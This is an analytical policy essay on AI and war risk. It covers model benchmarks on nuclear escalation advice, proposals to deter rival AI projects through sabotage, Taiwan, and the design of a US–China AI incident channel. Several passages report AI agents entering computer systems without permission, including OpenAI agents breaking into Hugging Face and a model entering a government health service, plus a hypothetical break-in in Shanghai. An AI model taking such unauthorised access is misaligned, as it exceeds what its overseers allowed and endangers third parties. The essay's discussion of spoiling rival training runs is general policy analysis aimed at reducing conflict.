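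The largest recent study suggests more restraint. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios and asked them to choose one option from a short list. They varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 per cent (ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM) of answers. Nearly all of these choices were threats, and every model chose actual use in less than 2 per cent of answers.

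Part of the difference from Payne's results arises because each of Payne's games included many decisions. A model that used nuclear weapons in 2 per cent of independent decisions would use them at least once in 28 per cent of 16-turn games, and Payne's games averaged about 16 turns. The rest of the difference probably comes from the design of the games. Payne's models were playing to win, faced an opponent that also escalated, and sometimes played with a known final turn.

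Jensen and colleagues also found that the advice was unstable. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. A staff officer who asked once might report a recommendation that the model would not have repeated. Models also chose a nuclear option more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 per cent). The difference might be bias or a fair reflection of the two countries' policies.

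Simulations like these can show that a model is inconsistent, or that a deadline changes its advice, before anyone relies on it. They can't measure how likely a real government using the model would be to go to war, because in these games no person questions the advice and nobody dies if it is bad. Few of the studies had people play under the same rules. One that did, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), gave models and national security experts the same imaginary crisis over Taiwan, and the models could be more aggressive than the experts. Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies, so a military should test the exact system it plans to use, with its own instructions and data, and ask each question many times.

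### Could AI reduce human error?

People make terrible mistakes in crises even without AI. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that advanced AI might be less subject to the emotions and mental limits behind many of those mistakes, and so reduce the risk of war by misperception. It could also give leaders more time to decide. If a leader has ten minutes to respond to a warning and analysts need six, four are left for the decision. AI that did the same analysis in one minute would leave nine.

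It is less clear whether emotion makes leaders more dangerous. Payne thinks fear strongly influenced how Kennedy and Khrushchev behaved in 1962, and suggests a lack of fear may be one reason models treated nuclear weapons as ordinary tools. Rendall and colleagues note that AI trained on human writing may also inherit human biases.

The case for AI is strongest when it checks people's work and weakest when it recommends an attack, because a false objection usually causes only a delay, while a false recommendation to attack can kill people. On the Vincennes, a system that kept warning the crew that the aircraft was climbing might have saved 290 lives. A system that checked whether every target's satellite image was the latest available could catch errors like those reported at Minab.

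### Comparing the safeguards

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made similar political commitments in 2022. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having now made statements of this kind, including Russia, India and Pakistan but not Israel or North Korea.

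These promises rule out the greatest danger, a machine that can start a nuclear war by itself. But they are not treaties, outsiders cannot easily check them, and states have not agreed on what "control" means. A president with five minutes to decide and a one-page summary written by AI is still formally in control. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear state would keep such a promise, because automation may appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. They cite the Soviet "dead hand", a system for retaliating if an attack killed the leadership. Hoffman writes that the version the Soviet Union built left the final step to a few officers in a bunker, so even that system might meet a loose definition of human control.

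A minimum decision time gives people time to exercise the judgement that promises of human control depend on. Suppose each minute of checking exposes 30 per cent of the remaining false alarms. After three minutes 34 per cent would still be undetected, and after ten minutes about 3 per cent. But waiting could be fatal if the attack is real. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine takes much less. A state whose own missile submarines would survive can wait and retaliate later, but a state with a few vulnerable launchers may not believe that it can. Outside nuclear war, waiting often does little harm. A military could require a day's delay and a fresh image before striking fixed targets such as buildings, and reserve fast approval for targets that move.

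People can use that time to check independent sensors. The United States already tries to confirm a missile attack with both satellites and radar, which work on different physical principles. To keep that protection when AI combines the data, officers must still be able to see each sensor's report separately and speak to the people who run it, as they did in 1979. This would probably have helped more than any other safeguard in the cases above, including Minab if the press accounts are right. It is also expensive, and a poorer nuclear state may have only one kind of sensor.

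Training officers to disagree with AI is relatively inexpensive. In exercises, instructors can plant wrong recommendations among the right ones and record how many each officer catches. They should also count the right recommendations that officers reject, since rejecting recommendations indiscriminately does not show judgement. It is also useful to have officers write down their own assessment before they see the machine's. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that the best designs make people verify the machine's answer, while simple explanations from the machine can increase misplaced trust. Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a political declaration that calls for training against automation bias. No experiment has yet shown how long the benefit of such training lasts or whether it holds in real combat.

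State B's officers in the hypothetical chain had time to use such safeguards, but they treated the failure of their communications as proof of an attack. If a rule had required a second kind of evidence, they would have checked with their radar operators and naval commanders, who could have reported that no missiles were in the air and that A's ships had not fired.

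## Weighing threats to sabotage a rival's AI programme

State B attacked a naval base because its officers misread a technical failure. A government with accurate information might also attack if it believed a rival's AI programme would soon leave it defenceless. Leaders are most tempted to attack preventively when they think the shift in power will be permanent and waiting can only weaken them.

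### Why a state might attack first

Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100 to each, and each would lose 20 by fighting, whoever won. B has a 45 per cent chance of winning a war today, so fighting now is worth 45 − 20 = 25 to B. Once A has superintelligence, B's chance would fall to 10 per cent, and fighting would be worth 10 − 20 = −10. A could then take everything, because B would rather have nothing than fight. A can promise today to leave B a share worth 30, which both would prefer to war, but B cannot make A keep the promise once A has superintelligence. In Fearon's theory of war, this is a commitment problem, which can cause a war even when neither side has any secrets.

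Nuclear weapons make sabotaging a rival's AI programme much less tempting. Suppose state B thinks that nuclear war would be ten times as bad as domination by its rival, A, and that sabotage would cut the chance of domination from 50 to 30 per cent. Sabotage is then worth the risk only if it adds less than 2 percentage points to the chance of nuclear war. If B thought domination was as bad as nuclear war, it would accept an increase of up to 20 points.

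In the early 1960s American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but China tested its first bomb in 1964 without interference. States have bombed nuclear programmes only in countries without nuclear weapons, namely Iraq, Syria and Iran. So far the same is true of data centres, such as the Amazon ones that Iran bombed in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

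Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They also expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and so be slower to attack. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might do the same if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

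Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also judge war unlikely. Writing for RAND, an American research organisation, they examine how leaders expect the balance of power to shift, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict is coming anyway. More surprisingly, they conclude that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. One possible reason is that the first state to have AGI would know what the technology could do, and might expect it to reduce the losses from an attack. They reached this conclusion by reasoning through three scenarios, since no such war has happened.

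According to the newsletter Import AI, one lesson of the final version of *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* is that people who warn governments how powerful AI may become could make an attack more likely. The reasoning is that leaders are most likely to attack if they believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

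*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes turning the temptation to attack into a deterrent called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could start a nuclear war without being destroyed itself.

They reason that a bid for superintelligence threatens other states whether it succeeds or fails. A state that keeps control of its system can dominate everyone else, and a state that loses control endangers everyone. Each power therefore has reason to threaten any project that looks like such a bid, and it can escalate in stages:

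1. It spies on the rival's leading AI projects.
2. It secretly sabotages a dangerous project, for example by having hackers or insiders spoil a training run.
3. It launches open cyberattacks, for example on a data centre's power or cooling.
4. It strikes data centres with missiles or bombs.
5. It threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI, at the risk of general war.

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the first stages to persuade a rival to stop before the last ones become necessary. To keep the threat from causing a war, they recommend that governments tell each other what would lead to each stage, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see into them.

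The threat of sabotage deters a state by making its bid for superintelligence likely to fail. David Abecassis objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the enormous stakes that give a state reason to threaten sabotage also make its rival hard to deter. The paper was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of superintelligence. Suppose a bid costs 1 unit and superintelligence would be worth 10 units to the winner. With an even chance of success, the bid is worth 5 − 1, or 4 units. Sabotage has to push the chance below 10 per cent to make the bid a losing one. If the prize is worth 100 units, sabotage has to push the chance below 1 per cent.

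Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, estimates how likely such a threat is to slow the United States. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or strikes, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that the threat works. The same guesses imply a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. The threat is therefore about two-thirds as likely to lead to a confrontation between nuclear powers as it is to work.

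For the threat of sabotage to keep the peace, rivals must be able to detect a dangerous AI project and know which actions would provoke sabotage. The sabotage must work without doing much other damage, and the victim must limit its retaliation. A state that holds back must also be better off for doing so.

### Seeing the danger and drawing the line

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on the first two conditions. The main contrasts, most of which come from Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, are these:

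| | Nuclear deterrence | Threats against AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | Launching a nuclear weapon | Getting too close to superintelligence |
| How rivals detect it | Satellites and radar can see missiles | Satellites can see data centres, but not what the models inside can do |
| When the response comes | After an attack | Before the rival has attacked anyone |
| What the response does | Destroys the attacker's cities | Delays or disables a project |
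| Whether it would work | Almost certainly | Unknown |

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, gives as its clearest example of a forbidden act a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation of AI entirely by themselves. Wildeford and Delaney object that a state could approach this in steps too small to justify an attack. Later events support this objection. METR estimated that AI caused most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace at a time when the company's AI had not yet replaced its human researchers. A rival that had forbidden "fully" automated research would have had to decide whether to tolerate this speedup, and how much more to allow.

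Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a line can be vague and still deter. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be. But a state can avoid attacking a power grid without giving up any of its normal activities. AI companies train better models all the time, and with a vague line they cannot know which model will provoke an attack.

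The critics also doubt that a rival would have time to respond. Abecassis thinks automated research might produce a decisive advantage before anyone could identify it and act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that rivals would have months or years under most projections, and that inspections could support an earlier threshold for action if those projections prove too optimistic.

Getting rivals to accept those inspections is also difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage will force them to, but Abecassis points out that a state cannot make a convincing threat about activity it cannot see. Hendrycks and Khoja expect spies to supply the first evidence, because security at most AI companies is lax. Relying on lax security fits poorly with the original strategy's request that companies tighten security so that terrorists cannot steal their models.

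Poor information makes the threat dangerous to the state that issues it as well. Suppose its analysts review the rival's projects every month, and each review has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that a forbidden project has begun. The chance of at least one such error in three years is about 52 per cent. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

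Hendrycks and Khoja regard this objection as a complaint about AI races in general. They have a point, since governments would spy on each other's projects and fear the worst even without a doctrine of sabotage. However, a government that has threatened sabotage is under pressure to act on doubtful evidence, because failing to act would make its later threats less believable.

### Limiting the damage

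The critics disagree with Hendrycks and Khoja about whether sabotage would work. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats the RAND objection that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the most advanced models depend on data centres too large and hot to hide underground easily, and on supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years.

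Who is right depends partly on how much damage the attacker needs to do. If a programme has 20 large data centres and each strike has an 80 per cent chance of success, the chance of disabling all 20 is about 1 per cent. But China is seven to nine months behind American developers, and might need only to delay them by about that long.

The United States could sabotage Chinese projects in return. If each side delays the other by six months, the gap between them stays the same. Abecassis reports that players in two tabletop exercises often behaved this way, and that both AI programmes slowed but neither stopped. Someone who mainly fears loss of control might welcome the delay, provided the developers did not make up the time by cutting tests.

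Past sabotage of nuclear programmes had limited effects. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges in Iran, probably hit only 11 per cent of the machines it could have affected, according to Abecassis. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq started a larger secret programme, whose extent inspectors discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. An attack on a visible AI project could likewise persuade a state to build the next one in secret.

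The condition concerning retaliation may be the hardest to meet. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same American warning to show that vague red lines can deter. But if the warning deters attacks on American infrastructure, it also makes a Chinese threat to sabotage American data centres less believable.

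Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. They expect other governments to accept this as they come to understand superintelligence. Wildeford and Delaney observe that training an AI model is currently ordinary business, unlike firing missiles at a data centre. Many data centres also serve banks, hospitals and the armed forces, so a strike on one AI project could look like an attack on the country.

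In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Five months later the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, so the comparison does little to show that such threats prevent war. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Mazarr considers MAIM a reversal of Cold War deterrence, which was stable because neither side could gain by striking first. Under MAIM, he argues, peace depends on each side's readiness to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two systems work differently, but say MAIM needs to hold only for some years, until states can build something more stable.

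### Giving the rival a reason to stop

The economist Thomas Schelling, who shaped much of deterrence theory, observed in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat to punish someone for continuing must come with an assurance that they won't be punished if they stop. MAIM's assurance is weak. Rehman and colleagues argue that a state which halts its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. It may lose more, since sabotage can fail and the rival may continue its own programme.

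Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage can be useful even against a state determined to continue. Such a state might choose safer methods, or divert money from research to protecting its data centres. Ignoring repeated warnings would also reveal its intentions. These benefits are real, but most of them would only slow a race.

Delaney suggests a better inducement for the United States to stop. If China were worried enough to attack American AI projects, it would probably also agree to limit its own, because sabotaging them while racing ahead would invite a much harsher response. The United States could then stop without giving China the lead. This depends on each side being able to verify the other's compliance, and on both governments being able to win domestic support for a compromise that opponents would call surrender.

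Mazarr prefers to reduce the temptation to attack. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that the United States disperse and protect its data centres so that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend making the AI industry more resilient, without trying to win the race or slow it. Hendrycks and colleagues want nearly the opposite, because the threat they propose works only while data centres remain visible and vulnerable.

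Protection helps even if intelligence about the rival is wrong. But a hidden and well-defended project may frighten a rival more than one it can see. Mazarr's plan also assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single step giving either side command over the other. The acceleration METR found in 2026 makes this less certain, though a doubling of one company's pace is still far from a sudden leap to dominance. If such a leap did seem near, a promise not to attack would be hard to keep.

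### When an accident looks like an attack

Large training runs often fail without sabotage. Meta reported in 2024 that training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips had stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, mostly because of hardware faults. Hendrycks and colleagues note that such unpredictability can hide sabotage. It can also lead to false accusations.

Suppose that in any month a large data centre has a 5 per cent chance of a serious accident and a 1 per cent chance of sabotage that would look the same. If its power system catches fire, the chance that it was sabotage is about 17 per cent. During a crisis, officials might put the monthly chance of sabotage at 10 per cent, and they would then think the same fire 69 per cent likely to be an attack. A rival's public threat of sabotage would give them a reason to raise their estimate of the monthly chance.

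In February 1898 the American battleship *Maine* exploded in Havana harbour, in Spanish-ruled Cuba, killing more than 260 people. Spain proposed a joint investigation, but the United States declined and held its own, which blamed a mine. Within ten weeks the two countries were at war. In 1976 a team working for the American admiral Hyman Rickover concluded that a fire in a coal bunker had probably caused the explosion. The countries were already quarrelling over Cuba, so the explosion was only one cause of the war, but it did much to turn American opinion against Spain.

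An AI system could create the same confusion, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. A government that found traces of a break-in at a damaged data centre might suspect foreign hackers before it suspected the model being trained there.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not require anyone to know who carried out an attack, because the damage stops the project either way. They are right about the damage, but they also expect early attacks to serve as warnings. A victim that blames faulty equipment will miss the warning, and one that blames the wrong country may retaliate against that country. To reduce both errors, data centre operators can preserve logs and damaged parts, and governments can wait for a technical finding before they accuse anyone.

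### Taiwan

Taiwan's factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, including those that American developers depend on. China claims Taiwan, and the United States is deliberately unclear about whether it would fight to defend the island. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to become a war.

The race could give China a new motive to blockade Taiwan, which would cut off new chips without an attack on American soil. If American developers normally doubled their stock of chips every year, a year without deliveries would leave them with half the computing power they had expected. The chips they already had would keep working, so a blockade would do little to stop a project that was close to success. The harm to Chinese companies that still use chips made in Taiwan is a reason for restraint, but American export controls have reduced their access to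 those chips and probably weakened that reason.

A dispute over Taiwan could also spread to AI. Delaney observes that attacks on data centres in the United States would seem less outlandish once fighting over the island had begun. Before any fighting, Washington might see a Chinese naval exercise as the start of an attempt to cut off its chip supply, and Beijing might see American measures to protect the chip factories as support for Taiwan's independence.

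Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make more of its advanced chips at home. This would make American AI less vulnerable to a blockade of Taiwan, but new factories take years to build. If Chinese leaders believed that control of Taiwan's chips would soon lose its value as leverage, they might be tempted to use it while they could.

### A checklist for judging a threat

Before a government threatens to sabotage a rival's AI programme, its advisers should be able to answer these questions:

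- **Detection:** Could their spies tell a forbidden project from an ordinary one, and how often would they be wrong?
- **The line:** If officials in both countries separately wrote down what would provoke an attack, would their answers match?
- **Effect:** How long would the sabotage delay the rival, after allowing for repairs and for sabotage in return?
- **Other damage:** Who else uses the targets, and how many people might die?
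- **Retaliation:** What would the government itself do if the rival carried out the same attack on its territory?
- **Reward:** What would the rival gain by stopping, and could it check that the other side had stopped too?
- **Accidents:** If a data centre burned down tomorrow, how would each side learn the cause before it had to respond?
- **Other disputes:** Could the threat, or the preparations for it, set off a conflict over something else, such as Taiwan?

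A threat is most likely to stabilise relations if it concerns an act that is easy to see, both sides know the consequences, and the rival can stop safely. If a government's advisers cannot say which activity would trigger the threat or how they would detect it, acting on the threat could punish ordinary research or come too late to stop a dangerous project. The United States and China probably still lack those answers. Meanwhile, either government can improve its intelligence and protect its data centres without making threats.

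## Setting up a warning channel between governments

An incident channel is an agreed line of communication that governments use to warn each other of serious AI incidents. If a government's data centre burned down during a crisis, it would want to hear from its rival before deciding whether to retaliate. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to create a channel, but they have not published the terms it would need to work. These include which incidents call for a message, who sends and receives it, what it contains, how the receiver verifies it, how soon someone must answer, and what neither side is promising. American and Soviet officials had to settle similar questions during the Cold War.

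### Three Cold War agreements

In the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long letter from Khrushchev. The following June the two governments agreed to link Washington and Moscow directly. The first hotline used teleprinters, because written messages are harder to misunderstand than speech and give leaders time to think. Each side wrote in its own language. Operators encrypted the messages with single-use random key tapes, so neither side had to reveal its secret codes. They also tested the line every hour, so a fault would go unnoticed for half an hour on average, compared with about 15 days if they had tested it monthly.

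The 1963 agreement required each government to deliver messages promptly to its leader, but it had no rule about when to send one. Both sides used the line in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty, President Johnson told Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought that the United States was entering the war.

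In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on when each had to notify the other. Each had to report immediately any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, and any unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems, if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. Each also had to announce in advance any missile launch that would go beyond its territory towards the other. But each side judged for itself whether an event was dangerous enough to report. Five days after the NORAD false alarm of November 1979, when newspapers had already reported it, Leonid Brezhnev complained to President Carter, whose government had apparently not volunteered an explanation.

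The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 dealt with more routine dangers. It required the American and Soviet navies to keep their ships at a safe distance, signal their intentions and not simulate attacks on each other. Naval officers exchanged information about incidents through their attachés and met each year to review them. They kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the shooting down of a South Korean airliner in 1983, probably because the work was technical and useful to both sides.

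The closest precedent for an AI warning channel dates from 2013, when the United States and Russia agreed to send warnings about serious cyber incidents through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, which operate day and night. In October 2016 the Obama administration used this channel to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election. Russia's reply was reportedly noncommittal.

### Calls that China did not take

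The United States and China have had a telephone link between their defence ministries since 2008. On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States, and the Pentagon immediately asked for a call between the two defence ministers. China refused, and later explained that the United States had not created the right atmosphere. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes an earlier failure in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake and American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Jiang Zemin, China's president, did not speak to President Clinton until a week later.

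China chose not to talk in 2023, so better equipment would not have helped. Chinese strategists have also worried that crisis lines encourage American patrols near China by making them less risky.

### What Washington and Beijing have announced

After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry said the two leaders had agreed on a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Lim and Kok write that the leaders discussed the idea during the visit but did not formalise it. On 20 September, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security.

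Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the dialogue took place within the existing trade talks. Cold War naval officers, by contrast, had their own forum. Holding the AI talks within the trade talks could make them fragile, because a breakdown in the trade talks could end both. In September the two leaders extended their trade truce by only two months.

At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington that month, each government published its own summary. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which differ slightly:

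| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the dialogue | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text does not use it. The two governments probably mean the same thing, because the Trump administration uses the term for AI in general. Still, an official who wanted to avoid sending a warning could take the term literally and argue that the channel covers only systems that do not yet exist. The two texts also give different dates, which matters less, though a meeting in October would have satisfied only the American text.

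Neither text defines an incident. In September, Bessent's test was whether an incident threatened national security. In a speech on 10 November, he described prompt warnings about serious incidents involving either country's models. An incident could meet one test but not the other. In June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, American officials might have seen no threat to national security, while Chinese officials might have suspected espionage.

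By 17 November the governments had not said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. Bessent and He, who led the September talks, are economic officials and would probably not be the first to hear about a break-in at night, so other offices may be better placed to run it. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. The AI channel's staff would need a link to that military line, because an AI system that disabled a military server could alarm commanders long before a technical agency knew the cause.

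It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), and their conversation about AI guardrails may have counted as the exchange. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) lists this agreement among the achievements he claimed for the trip but does not mention the incident channel. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue by early December. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami later that month.

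### A draft channel

The rules below are one way to fill the gaps. The deadlines are illustrative.

| Question | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Which incidents? | An AI system from one country enters or damages computers in the other without permission, or a planned announcement or test could look like a threat. |
| Who staffs it? | A technical officer and a diplomat in each capital, day and night, with direct lines to military commanders and national leaders. |
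| What does a message contain? | What happened, where and when, whether it is continuing, what the sender is doing about it, and when the next message will come. |
| How does the receiver know it is genuine? | Staff send written text, encrypted with one-time keys that embassies deliver, and test the line every hour. |
| How fast? | Developers report within 15 minutes of recognising an incident, and duty officers send a first message within another 15. The receiver confirms receipt within 10 minutes and replies within two hours, even if only to say that it doesn't know yet. |
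| What does it not require? | Neither side has to admit fault, hand over a model, accept inspectors or stop developing AI. |

The trigger for sending a warning depends partly on how an event could look to the receiver, because the sender already knows whether it meant any harm. Sending warnings as written text protects against a newer danger, that AI can imitate a leader's voice. Encrypting the text with one-time keys protects against another, that a mathematical discovery can weaken ordinary encryption. Such a discovery cannot break a truly random key that is used only once and kept secret.

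The deadlines are short because a crisis may leave little time. State B's officers in the hypothetical chain had perhaps an hour. Suppose A's developer needs 20 minutes to recognise what its system has done and 15 to report it. If officials then take 45 minutes to agree on a text and translate it, the message arrives after 80 minutes, too late to prevent the strike. A duty officer with a pre-translated form and the authority to send it could deliver the message after 50 minutes.

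The warning channel depends on companies telling their own government about incidents. Even California's 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that endanger lives is too slow for this. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the American proposal lacked private-sector involvement. OpenAI seems willing in principle. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that the company called in September for governments and infrastructure operators to set up secure channels for sharing information about threats.

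The last rule matters for American support. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science policy, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A channel that required either side to stop a project would go beyond exchanging warnings.

### AI agents break into the other country's systems

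Suppose that agents in an American developer's hacking test break into a cloud company in Shanghai. The developer discovers this at 14:05, and by 14:35 the duty officer in Washington could send:

> An American company found at 14:05 UTC that AI agents in one of its tests had entered computers at a cloud company in Shanghai without permission. The company is stopping the test. We do not yet know whether every agent has stopped. The attached list gives the company's name and the internet addresses the agents used. We will write again by 16:30.

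The message does not deny that the US government ordered the break-in. The duty officer probably thinks it did not, but might not know about a secret intelligence operation. A denial should come later, from an official with the authority to check. Within a day, a fuller message could describe what the agents copied or changed and how to remove anything they left behind.

The American side would have several reasons to withhold details. The agents may have used a software weakness that American networks share, and describing it would help Chinese hackers. The message would also reveal something about the model's abilities and how long the developer failed to notice the break-in. American spies might already be inside the same Chinese network, and a thorough clean-up could expose them. The draft therefore gives the addresses to help the victim block the agents, but leaves out the method.

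OpenAI did not connect the Hugging Face break-in to its own models until a week after the break-in ended. A government cannot warn anyone about an incident it has not discovered, so the victim also needs a way to ask. The 1971 agreement allowed each side to request information, and the draft's two-hour deadline should apply to such requests. If China sent the times and addresses of a break-in, American officials could pass them to every major developer and tell each one to search its logs.

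### A developer finds weaknesses in widely used cryptography

On 5 December 2026 two American developers disclosed a discovery of this kind. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the companies said that while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they saw no immediate threat to the public. They said the findings do not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

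No model had escaped or attacked anyone, so the discovery would not clearly count as an incident. Yet Chinese officials could easily wonder whether the United States could now read their military messages. The best model here is the 1971 rule on announcing missile launches. A day before the companies' statement, Washington could have sent:

> Tomorrow two American companies will announce that AI systems have found mathematical weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. They will not publish their methods. We know of no effect on the newer American post-quantum standards, and we advise your operators to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography.

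Almost everything in this message was about to become public, so Washington would have lost little by sending it. It is not publicly known whether Washington warned Beijing. The United States did brief Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Three days before the companies' statement, the US National Security Agency had publicly urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. A Chinese analyst who noticed that advice would have had reason to ask what had prompted it.

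A more useful message would name the affected algorithms, but the sender would fear revealing those names most. They would show Chinese researchers where to look and might lead China to repair systems that American spies hoped to read. Even a message saying only that some algorithms are safe would narrow the search. If eight algorithms could be affected and the message rules out five, researchers would have only three left to study.

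Keeping the names secret helps for only a limited time, though. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so others probably can too. If China's lag in AI applies to this kind of mathematics, its developers might find the weaknesses within a year without help. The United States could use that time to move its networks to the new standards, and then share the names before Chinese developers or criminals found the weaknesses themselves.

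### Exposure, deception and silence

Both cases show that a warning can expose a weakness, and a government that fears this may say nothing. Governments can address this by limiting the information in the first message. Kyle Chan of Brookings has suggested that cooperation could begin with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that a notification system requires only that both countries accept they are vulnerable, not that they have strategic trust.

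A government can also lie, and the hotline could prove that a message came from Moscow but not that it was true. In December 1979, after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, Carter protested to Brezhnev over the hotline. Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops, although they had just killed its leader.

Officials can weigh a warning by comparing how likely a rival would be to send it after an accident and after an attack. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 40 per cent chance that a break-in was a deliberate American attack. They expect the United States to send a warning in 80 per cent of accidents, and to send one as a cover story in 30 per cent of attacks. A warning then lowers the chance of an attack from 40 to 20 per cent. If the warning also includes logs that the victim can check and that would expose a real operation, and Washington would send those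 in 60 per cent of accidents but only 5 per cent of attacks, the chance of an attack falls from 40 to about 5 per cent.

Having a channel also creates a danger. On the same figures, if no warning came, Chinese officials would raise their estimate of the chance of an attack from 40 to 70 per cent, because they would expect an honest government to report an accident. They would be wrong to do so if American developers often failed to notice their own accidents. If warnings followed only 30 per cent of accidents, Chinese officials could infer nothing from silence. Before relying on the channel, the two governments should therefore tell each other how long their developers usually take to detect a break-in, and practise with invented incidents.

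An angry government can refuse to answer, however good the equipment and however often officials have practised. Regular use might help, since officials who exchange test messages every hour and reports of minor incidents every month would have to break a habit to stay silent. Keeping the work with technical staff might help too, as it did for the two navies. Messages should also be useful without a reply. In a dispute like the one in 2023, China might refuse a call from the American defence secretary but still use a list of addresses to block the agents.

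## Choosing what an international agreement should limit

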